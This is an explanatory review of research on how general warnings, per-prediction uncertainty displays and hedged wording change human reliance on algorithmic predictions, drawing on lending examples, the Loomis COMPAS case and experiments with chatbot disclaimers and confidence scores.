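# How warnings, uncertainty displays and friction change the way people use algorithmic predictions

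## Uncertain predictions and how people rely on them

A loan officer deciding whether to lend sees the applicant's income and debts, along with a "high risk" label from a statistical model trained on the bank's past borrowers. The model estimates a 52% probability that the applicant will default. At 49%, the label would have been "low risk". The officer sees the label but not the estimate, and the label would be the same if the estimate were 95%.

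When courts, hospitals and employers use predictions, an algorithm estimates how likely an outcome is for one person, and a human who has seen the estimate makes the decision. The hope is that people will catch the algorithm's mistakes and still benefit from its strengths. They often fail to, so designers have added warnings, displays of uncertainty and deliberate delays to the screens that officers, judges and doctors use. To judge these additions, readers need to know what a model's uncertainty about a case consists of and how researchers tell good use of a prediction from bad.

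### From a probability to a label

A cut-off turns the probability into a prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a legal and technical study of lending and reoffending predictions in the United Kingdom, assumes the simplest rule, in which the model outputs whichever of two labels is more probable. This puts the cut-off at 0.5, but it can be set elsewhere. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan has reason to predict default at a lower probability. Some tools have several cut-offs. RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending, computes a probability from 43 features of the inmate and sorts it into low, medium or high risk, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026).

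The 52% is meaningful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If it is, about 52 of every 100 applicants given a 52% risk will default. Nobody can check this on a single applicant, who will either default or repay, or do neither if refused the loan. Calibration alone also doesn't make a model useful. In Singh and Castillo's data, 39% of 17,542 prison releases ended in recidivism, so a model that gave every inmate a 39% risk would be calibrated on those data but would not help anyone decide about a particular inmate. Sargeant and colleagues point out that neural networks may be accurate yet badly calibrated. A model that is calibrated for the whole population may also be poorly calibrated for a group within it.

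To act on uncertainty, a system needs a number for it. The usual choice is Shannon entropy, measured in bits. For an outcome with probability p,

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

Entropy is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 1 bit. It falls to about 0.88 bits at 0.7, 0.47 at 0.9 and zero at 1. The curve is symmetrical, so 0.3 has the same entropy as 0.7. If the bank flags every prediction with an entropy of at least 0.9 bits, it flags every applicant between about 0.32 and 0.68, including ours. It doesn't flag an applicant at 0.7, although a calibrated model is wrong about three in ten such people. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 bits widens the band to roughly 0.24–0.76.

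With only two outcomes, flagging predictions above an entropy threshold is equivalent to flagging probabilities in a band around 0.5. The band stays centred on 0.5 even if the bank uses a different cut-off. If the bank labels everyone above 0.2 "high risk", an applicant at 0.21 barely meets the cut-off, but the prediction has an entropy of 0.74 bits and isn't flagged. The flags also depend on how well the model is calibrated. If it assigns a 0.9 probability of default to people of whom 60% default, the computed entropy is 0.47 bits instead of 0.97, so highly uncertain predictions aren't flagged.

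### Chance and ignorance

Two loan applicants can have the same 52% predicted chance of default for different reasons. The first resembles thousands of the bank's past borrowers, about half of whom defaulted after losing a job or falling ill, which the bank could not have predicted from their files. The second has a credit history from abroad and an unusual pattern of income. The bank has lent to hardly anyone similar, so the 52% is little better than a guess.

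Uncertainty that comes from chance is *aleatoric*, and uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge is *epistemic*. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa", which means either "head" or "tail". Someone who doesn't know Swahili is as unsure of the word's meaning as of how the coin will land, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word. Epistemic uncertainty can come from having too little data or from the modeller's choice of model type, such as a straight-line formula for a curved relationship.

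The entropy of a single probability does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and both applicants' predictions have an entropy of 0.999 bits. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes and criticises a common way to separate them, which uses all the models that remain plausible given the data. The epistemic part is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. For the ordinary applicant, every plausible model gives about 0.5, so the epistemic part is about zero. If half the plausible models put the unusual applicant near 0 and half near 1, the average is still about 0.5, but each model's own entropy is near zero, so almost the whole bit is epistemic.

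Such rival models exist in practice. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) lists credit scoring, criminal sentencing and medical diagnosis as fields where equally accurate models disagree about individuals, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes predictions about patients that depend on the random seed used in training. The amount of disagreement varies from tool to tool. Singh and Castillo found that similarly accurate models for the Catalan data agreed substantially more often than the worst-case theory guarantees.

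The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. *Position* (2025), a critique of the distinction as researchers apply it to language models, considers a learner left with two possible models, each certain of a different outcome. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum under the subtraction above, but close to zero under a rival definition that counts the remaining models. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, notes that uncertainty due to chance can also shrink when someone measures another feature of the case. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not due to chance remains however much more of the usual data is collected, though one observation of a different sort would remove it. Roughly similarly, a bank that refuses every applicant of a certain type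 never learns whether they would repay, however long it operates, though a few trial loans might show it.

If the officer had to decide on the spot, the source of the uncertainty behind the 52% might not matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that it starts to matter once the decision-maker can refuse, delay or gather information. A loan officer can usually do at least one of these, and for the unusual applicant, a letter from a foreign bank might resolve the uncertainty. The officer couldn't learn this from a flag based on entropy alone.

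### Following, checking and overriding

Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the prediction. It is a behaviour that experimenters can observe, whereas trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. *Overreliance* is following a wrong prediction, and *underreliance* is rejecting a right one.

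Those two words name errors, and psychologists have other terms for the habits of mind that can produce them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. An officer who refuses the loan without opening the bank statements shows automation bias even if the applicant would have defaulted. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would take from a person. *Anchoring* is the pull of a first number or opinion on later judgement. An officer who sees the label "high risk" first may study the whole file carefully and still judge the applicant to be riskier than the file warrants. A prompt to look at the evidence is an obvious remedy for automation bias but a much less obvious one for anchoring.

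The crudest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the system's output. It counts people who would have reached the same answer alone, and it ignores whether the answer was right. Most experiments therefore use three steps: the participant decides, sees the prediction, and may then revise. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 worked this way. The switch fraction, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it, is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant moves to the system's answer. Schemmer and colleagues go further and split the disagreements by who was right:

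- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the prediction was right, the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the prediction was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Someone who always follows the AI's prediction scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never does scores the reverse. Only a person who can tell good predictions from bad ones scores high on both. Schemmer and colleagues showed each participant 16 hotel reviews that a classifier had labelled genuine or fake, chosen so that eight of the labels were wrong, which gave them enough wrong predictions to measure. The classifier's accuracy was normally 86%, so participants saw errors far more often than users of the same tool would, as often happens in experiments of this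 kind.

The three-step design has another drawback. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decision-makers never record a judgement before they see the prediction, and that people who do may anchor on their first guess. The alternative is to show the case and the prediction together, then count how often people agree with correct predictions and how often they override wrong ones. In one experiment from November 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations in words raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), so the overall gain was not evidence that they had become better at spotting errors.

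Studies define overreliance differently, which can mislead readers. Many researchers count a case as overreliance when the prediction and the final decision are both wrong, even if the officer would have been wrong without the prediction. Schemmer and colleagues don't count it if the officer would have been wrong anyway, because the prediction changed nothing.

A deeper objection is that all these counts rely on hindsight. Following a calibrated 70% prediction may be sensible, even though it will turn out wrong three times in ten. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and weighs it perfectly. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following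 it in the wrong cases, given how often one follows it. Any reviewer will miss some errors in predictions near 50%. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person may learn to see, from random errors, which have none. If our applicant's 52% is due to chance, reading the same file more closely will not reveal how the case will turn out.

### Why less agreement need not mean better decisions

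When people agree with a model less often, it does not necessarily mean that they have begun to think for themselves. Schoeffer and colleagues show why with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases.

| What the person does | Right predictions followed (of 70) | Wrong predictions overridden (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
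| Follows 90, chosen blindly | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| Follows 70, chosen blindly | 49 | 9 | 58 |
| Follows 70, with some skill | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Follows 70, with perfect skill | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A warning that moved people from the second row to the third would cut the number of wrong predictions they follow from 27 to 21, but eight more decisions in every hundred would be wrong, because each blind override swaps a 70% chance of being right for a 30% chance. If only the drop from 27 to 21 were reported, the warning would seem to have reduced overreliance successfully. The three rows with 70 predictions followed have the same agreement fraction, but their accuracy ranges from 58% to 100%. Better models leave less room for overriding. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who follows fewer than 80 predictions in 100 will do worse than the model alone, even if they choose the best predictions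 to override.

The same calculation supports concentrating on uncertain predictions. If the model's confidence is well calibrated, blindly overriding predictions made with 90% confidence loses an average of 0.8 correct decisions per override, compared with only 0.04 at 52% confidence. Whether doubting uncertain predictions improves decisions depends on whether the person has relevant information that the model lacks.

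Designers can intervene in several ways. A general warning describes the tool's limits in the same words for every case. An uncertainty display puts a number, phrase, colour or chart beside each prediction to show how uncertain it is. A flag marks only the predictions whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Withholding hides those predictions, so that the officer decides without them. Friction adds a delay, an extra step or a demand for thought before the person sees the prediction or makes the decision, in some or all cases.

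## General warnings about a tool's limits

A general warning takes the least work of these designs, because someone writes it once and attaches it to every case. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court required this kind of warning for a widely used risk score. Sentencing judges who receive the score must also receive a written list of its shortcomings. Researchers have since tested that list on people with jury experience, and others have tested the short disclaimers that appear beside chatbot answers.

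### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the majority opinion by Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), says the sentencing judge received a background report with an assessment from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three bars, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism, each on a scale from one to ten. The score places the defendant among people with a similar history and is not meant as a forecast for that one person. Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret.

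Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. His report already carried a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still cited them as a factor in determining the appropriate sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis received two consecutive sentences totaling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

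Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, the score judged him by group statistics, and it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It said that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history in the COMPAS report, and could argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong. It also said that a score weighed alongside other factors gave the judge fuller information and so helped to fit the sentence to the individual, though it accepted that basing the sentence on the score alone would raise due process problems. On the third argument, it reasoned that taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and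 the Supreme Court concluded that the score had carried "little or no weight".

The court barred judges from using the score to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision, and judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Yet the court allows judges to use the score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, and a judge who diverts someone because of a low score has surely used it to help decide whether to imprison them.

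Every background report with a COMPAS score must list the limits on its use and should add five cautions:

- The makers have invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the tool weighs factors and arrives at scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can pick out high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately classes minority offenders as higher risk.
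- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Tools of this kind need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the Department of Corrections' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads this list still doesn't know how often COMPAS is right. The court had conflicting evidence on that. A New York study had found the tool's accuracy satisfactory, but a 2007 study for California had found no sound evidence that it predicted recidivism there. A later Californian study had judged its general recidivism scale adequate but not its violence scale. The court said it was in no position to evaluate this research. Its caution about group data applies to every statistical prediction, even a perfectly calibrated one. The caution about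 Wisconsin doesn't indicate whether local scores run too high or too low. Only the caution about minority offenders singles out particular defendants. It is hard to see how a judge could act on it without adjusting the score for race, and Chief Justice Roggensack wrote in her concurrence that race is an improper factor in sentencing.

Roggensack joined the result but insisted that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. This distinction is hard to enforce because nobody observes the sentence the judge would have passed without the score. The Supreme Court had only the trial judge's own account of what that sentence would have been. Justice Abrahamson, also concurring, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case, which would be closer to friction than to a warning. She added that the Supreme Court had refused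 to accept a brief from Northpointe, then repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and received few answers.

Critics doubted from the start that warnings would restrain judges. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes the law professor Danielle Citron, who said that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that the court eased its worries about risk scores without reducing the harm they do. Later cases addressed other issues. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) recounts that Wisconsin's Court of Appeals reversed a sentence in *State v. Bolstad* (2021) because the trial court hadn't stated its grounds. In *Henderson v. Stensberg* (2020), a federal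 court let a claim of racial bias in COMPAS go forward under the equal protection clause, which Loomis had not invoked. Neither ruling shows whether reading the warnings changes the sentences judges give.

### Testing the court's warnings

*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the court's warnings in an experiment with 878 lay people in the United States who had jury experience. The researchers used fifty past cases and knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated how likely the defendant was to reoffend, said how confident they were and decided whether to grant bail. The researchers varied the warning and the conditions around it.

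| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | Risk estimates and confidence changed, but bail decisions did not |
| Easily accessible wording | Essentially the same |
| Added information that machine predictions have low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| No unaided decision before the prediction | Bail decisions still unaffected |
| More cases of violent crime, with predictions of general or violent recidivism | Results unchanged |
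| Feedback on outcomes and rewards for accuracy | A small, weakly significant effect |
| Feedback, rewards and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, and more so where it was nearer the truth |

The court's warnings did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Rewriting the warnings in plain language made no difference, so legal language wasn't the obstacle. The result also didn't depend on whether participants had committed to a first answer.

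People could change their estimates without changing their decisions because a bail decision is yes or no, and it changes only when the estimate crosses the person's threshold. Someone who refuses bail above a 50% risk will still refuse it if a warning lowers their estimate from 70% to 62%. A warning can change the decision only in cases near the threshold. A researcher who had recorded only the estimates might have concluded that the warnings worked.

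Participants may also have relied too little on the predictions for the warnings to make much difference. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, an earlier bail experiment with lay people by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, found that machine advice had only a small effect on participants' decisions, and that telling them afterwards what had happened did not make them follow the advice more. The null result is therefore weaker evidence against warnings in places where people follow a tool closely.

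The last row of the table needs more care than the others because it combines graphics with feedback and rewards, which had already produced a weakly significant effect on their own. The effect became significant once graphics were added, but that doesn't establish that the graphics caused the increase. Still, this combination was the only version with a clear effect on behaviour, and it drove people away from the better advice.

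### One warning for every case

A general warning is the same in every case, so it can lower someone's opinion of a tool but doesn't show which of the tool's predictions are good. It can get people who follow the tool too often to follow it less, but they need other information to know which predictions to follow.

They can still help someone who knows something about each case. Suppose a tool is right with probability *a*, a person who disagrees with it is right with probability *c*, and the two make their errors independently. With two possible outcomes, one of them must be right, and the probability that it is the tool is

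a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c].

When a person and a tool disagree, the tool is right more than half the time exactly when its accuracy, *a*, is greater than the person's chance of being right, *c*. Someone who believes that the tool is right 80% of the time should therefore follow it whenever they are less than 80% sure of their own answer. If the true figure is 65% and a warning lowers their belief to that level, they will start to keep their own answer when they are between 65% and 80% sure. At 70% they are right to do so, because the tool is right in only 44% of such disagreements. The warning has improved their decisions, but they used their own confidence to choose which predictions to override. If that confidence doesn't match how often they are right, the additional overrides are no better than overrides made at random.

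Jurors deciding about bail probably had little of this private knowledge. Justice Abrahamson's concurrence in *Loomis* cites a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests performed as well as COMPAS. A participant reading about a defendant is likely to see much the same facts the tool uses, and so has little independent reason to trust one score and doubt another.

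This account fits the finding that participants did not get better at spotting future offenders. It doesn't explain why their bail decisions stayed the same, since a uniform loss of trust could have changed many decisions without improving them. At first sight, it also fits badly with the result for the strongest version. Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that reliance fell more where the advice was nearer the truth, but a warning that doesn't help people tell good advice from bad might be expected to reduce reliance on both equally.

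People can produce that pattern by discounting all of the tool's advice equally, though. Suppose people who initially disagree with a tool have some skill at recognising good advice. They switch to its answer in 50% of the cases where it is right and 25% of those where it is wrong. A warning then makes them abandon half of their switches in both kinds of case. Reliance falls by 25 percentage points where the tool is right and by 12.5 where it is wrong. The better people are at choosing when to follow advice, the more good advice an indiscriminate warning can make them reject. The experiment doesn't establish that this happened, and participants may instead have drawn the wrong lessons from their feedback.

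### What jurors can show about judges

The experimenters controlled who saw which warning, so they could attribute differences between the groups to the warnings. This is good evidence about lay people, and part of it should apply to judges too. The list of warnings contains no information about the case at hand, and legal training doesn't change that. Abrahamson's account of the oral argument in *Loomis* suggests that legal training doesn't teach judges to understand risk scores either.

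Unlike the participants, judges see the defendant, read a full background report and hear two lawyers argue about it. They may therefore have better grounds for deciding which scores to doubt, which could make the same warning more useful to them. Judges must also give reasons that an appeal court can examine, and defence lawyers can quote the cautions in argument. A warning might affect sentences in these ways even if it had no effect on a person reading it alone at a screen.

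Other differences could make judges less responsive. They see the same list in report after report and may have settled views on the tool and on crime. The experiment also concerned bail, where the risk of reoffending is central, while a sentence serves purposes such as punishment and deterrence, to which a risk score has little relevance. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues accept that full validity would require real judges. Researchers in an EU experiment, described in a later section, told working professionals that their AI might discriminate. The size and even the direction of any effect of the *Loomis* cautions on judges remain unknown.

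### Disclaimers on chatbots

Millions of people now see a general warning whenever they use a chatbot, usually that it can make mistakes. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a disclaimer of this type that encouraged users to verify a language model's answers. They randomly assigned 400 participants to receive advice with the disclaimer, with one of two other interventions, or on its own. Each participant answered two difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. Correct answers earned a bonus at both stages.

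The interventions reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people rely less on the advice in general, even when it was useful. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. On those questions, it also made people's confidence better match the quality of the advice when they followed it.

The difference between the tasks makes sense if the effect of a general warning depends on what users can add to the tool's advice. A disclaimer can prompt a reader to go back to an LSAT argument and look for the flaw, but nobody can count the beans hidden behind other beans in a photograph. This explanation is a conjecture, and the favourable result rests on two questions and roughly a hundred people per condition. Bo and colleagues also report that, across the interventions, participants' confidence generally rose more when they had made the wrong choice about whether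 to follow the advice. This would weaken any general warning, because people whose confidence misleads them in this way are badly placed to decide which answers need checking.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI answers that may contain errors, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these studies, by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students who saw the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as readily as students who saw no warning. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation.

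Blanchard and colleagues distinguish whether a warning makes people suspect an error, whether it makes them check, and whether they still follow the answer. Most of the studies measured whether people followed the answer, and few measured suspicion directly, so when a disclaimer fails, it is often unclear whether users ignored it or became wary but found checking too much work. The jurors changed their estimates but not their decisions, which, like the result from Spearing and colleagues, suggests that people noticed the warning but didn't act on it. The reviewers found more reliable effects from features that make checking easier, such as source citations.

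By contrast, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, set in a medical context, in which warnings about AI errors and biases made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases. One reason may be that a bias is a systematic error, so people who have learned to expect errors have a pattern to find. In the *Loomis* setting, much of the prediction error may instead be due to chance.

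If so, a better general warning would describe where the tool tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people descriptions of this kind for an AI system. The descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately across three domains. Such a description can help even if it is the same for every case, because the reader can tell which cases it fits.

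Wisconsin had the material for a more specific warning. According to the Department of Corrections' own manual, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The manual also states that staff are expected to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the score doesn't reflect. Bradley quotes both passages in the judgment, but the court included neither in its cautions for judges.

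## Showing how uncertain each prediction is

Unlike a general warning, an uncertainty display gives information about the case at hand. The loan officer would see "52%" beside the "high risk" label on our applicant's file, and "95%" beside the same label on another. In many experiments, people who can see this difference follow high-confidence predictions more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions often don't improve.

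An uncertainty display helps only if the model's uncertainty is higher when the model is wrong, and if the officer notices and understands the number. The officer also needs something better to go on when the number casts doubt on the prediction, such as knowledge the model lacks or a source to consult. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold, and an early experiment did not meet the last one.

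### When people have nothing to add

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and how many in ten people who shared each fact earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they made their own guess in each of 40 more, then chose between it and the model's. Half the participants also saw a confidence score, which showed how many times in ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that the scores closely matched how often the model was right.

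The confidence scores changed behaviour as intended. Participants switched to the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level when they couldn't see the scores. Seeing the scores made them switch much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60%. But the accuracy of their final answers didn't improve significantly.

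Participants working alone were right in 65% of cases, and the model was right in 75%. The model also did better at every level of confidence, because the cases that were hard for it were also hard for people. When the model was uncertain, participants who fell back on their own answer did no better than its weak guess. When it was confident, they mostly agreed with it already, so there were few disagreements that the confidence score could help resolve. The best rule based on the score alone was to accept every prediction, which doesn't require a score.

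Zhang and colleagues also trained a second model without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and told participants that they knew something the model didn't. This made no significant difference to how often people switched. But the extra information was of very little use, since the second model was 83% accurate in testing and the full one was 84% accurate. A loan officer who knows that an applicant has just signed a permanent contract may have much more useful information.

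Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested uncertainty displays with visual puzzles in which the solver works out a missing panel. They divided 100 participants into five groups and gave everyone ten hard puzzles, chosen so that the AI's answer was right in six. People working alone solved 24.6%, while the four groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw the AI's probability for every possible answer scored highest, but not significantly higher than the group that saw only the prediction.

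Participants could have used those probabilities better. The researchers later calculated the results of a simple rule that accepts the AI's answer if its top probability leads the runner-up by more than a set margin, and otherwise keeps the participant's answer. The rule would have solved 69.5% of the puzzles. It accepted 95% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 76% for participants, but corrected slightly fewer errors than they did. Participants therefore fell short of the rule mainly because they overrode good predictions that had a clear lead. Cohen and colleagues did not test the rule on new participants. It belongs with the deferral designs in a later section.

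They also gave LSAT questions to 80 other people, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw probabilities got 47.0% right, and those who saw only the prediction got 48.5%. With probabilities, people corrected more of the AI's errors (35.0% instead of 27.5%) but accepted fewer of its correct answers (55.0% instead of 62.5%). Because the AI was right more often than wrong, the losses slightly outweighed the gains. A written explanation from the language model raised accuracy to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. Readers can check an explanation's argument against the question, which they can't do with a probability. Similar explanations brought no such gain on the visual puzzles.

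### Uncertainty that does not track errors

The researchers in these experiments could hope that low confidence pointed to errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) examined that assumption in a game where a person describes a puzzle piece and a language model has to pick it out of 24. The researchers first measured GPT-4.1's confidence by the probabilities it assigned while writing its choice. These averaged 97%, but the model chose the right piece only 53% of the time. When they instead asked the model to state how likely each piece was, its average confidence in its choice was a realistic 55%.

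Confidence needs to be realistic on average and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The model that gives every inmate a 39% risk fails the second requirement. A common measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.65 across all the moves, but only 0.50 across the harder ones that the researchers later showed to people.

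The model became appropriately less certain when instructions were vaguer. But filling the board with look-alike pieces raised its error rate from 19% to 50% and barely changed its uncertainty, because it tended to choose one of the look-alikes about as confidently as it would have chosen the right piece. A display based on this uncertainty measure would give little warning of such mistakes.

The researchers then asked 210 people to read recorded exchanges and say whether they would accept each of the model's moves. About 36% of the moves were right. Each participant saw one version of the exchanges. In one version, the researchers used their knowledge of the answers to add expressions of doubt to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In another, they added the same expressions wherever the model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold.

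| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description plus doubt on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Description plus doubt based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With perfect targeting, expressions of doubt worked about as well as letting people see the board. If 36% of moves are right, the rates in the table mean that people made the correct choice, accepting a right move or questioning a wrong one, about 67% of the time. The figure is 56% with the description alone and 54% with doubt based on the model's own uncertainty. Of the 42 moves marked in that last version, 29 (69%) were wrong, hardly more than the 64% of all moves that were wrong, so the mark was almost no help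 in deciding which moves to question. People still took it seriously, accepting 49% of the right moves that carried it, compared with 87% of the same moves without it.

The differences between the self-assessed doubt and the plain description were not statistically significant, and participants only reported what they would do. Still, the comparison isolates the problem well because both versions used the same wording, and its usefulness depended on where it appeared.

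### Intervals, frequencies and colours

For *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues built a tool that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need and how many will be absent. They tested it with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants with long experience of planning shifts. A dark line showed the most likely value for each day, and a lighter band around it showed the 95% prediction interval, the range meant to contain the actual value 95 times in 100. A help text explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

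Staff had little trouble finding the days when they needed to change the plan. But when the researchers asked them which days had the most uncertain absence forecasts, they found an average of 44% of the correct days, and only a quarter of the days they named were correct. When the display also showed last month's forecasts beside what had happened, the share of correct days they found rose to 75%. On a similar question about demand for care, scores were lower with this version, but not significantly. Staff always used this version last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

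The band also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions, from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Some loss of confidence is sensible when a forecast is uncertain, but planners who can't tell which days are uncertain may feel less sure of the whole plan instead of just those days.

Other formats seem easier to read. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which expressing uncertainty as a frequency ("7 out of 10" instead of "70%") helped people adjust their reliance and reduced their tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed. They also cite Prabhudesai and colleagues, who watched 17 lay people estimate house prices using a model whose uncertainty was displayed as a quantile dot plot. This plot shows the possible values as a pile of equally likely dots, so a viewer can count the dots above or below a price. Seeing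 the uncertainty led participants to reason more deliberately and rely less on the model.

Colour has had some success where it carried accurate information. Radensky and colleagues, as described in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), used wording and colour coding together to show how confident a music recommender was. Accurate signals raised trust the most and did not encourage overreliance, though people could still reject good recommendations. But making scores easier to read doesn't help with the problem that Zhang and colleagues found, because their scores were already frequencies and participants evidently understood them, yet accuracy did not change.

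### Hedges and highlighted words

Language models can express uncertainty within the answer itself. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when different phrases introduced it. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". All the rates are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, but the gap between the weakest and strongest phrases is far too large to be due to chance.

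People thus treat a weak hedge almost as an instruction to ignore the answer. If a model is right 60% of the time when it writes "I'm not sure, maybe it's", nearly everyone will discard those answers even though most of them are right. This may or may not do harm, depending on what people do next.

Kim and colleagues asked 404 participants difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. One group saw answers that expressed no doubt. In a second group, some answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…"), and in a third, some expressed it impersonally ("It's not clear, but…"). Participants could follow the links in an answer and use other sources.

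The first-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the system, made them agree with it less often, and raised the share of their final answers that were correct. According to an exploratory analysis, accuracy improved because people followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant.

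The experiment found higher accuracy with the first-person wording, but Poelitz and colleagues cite it as evidence that hedging reduced acceptance "without improving accuracy". They conclude that hedges can shift reliance without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, which fits their own results for badly placed hedges much better than it fits this experiment.

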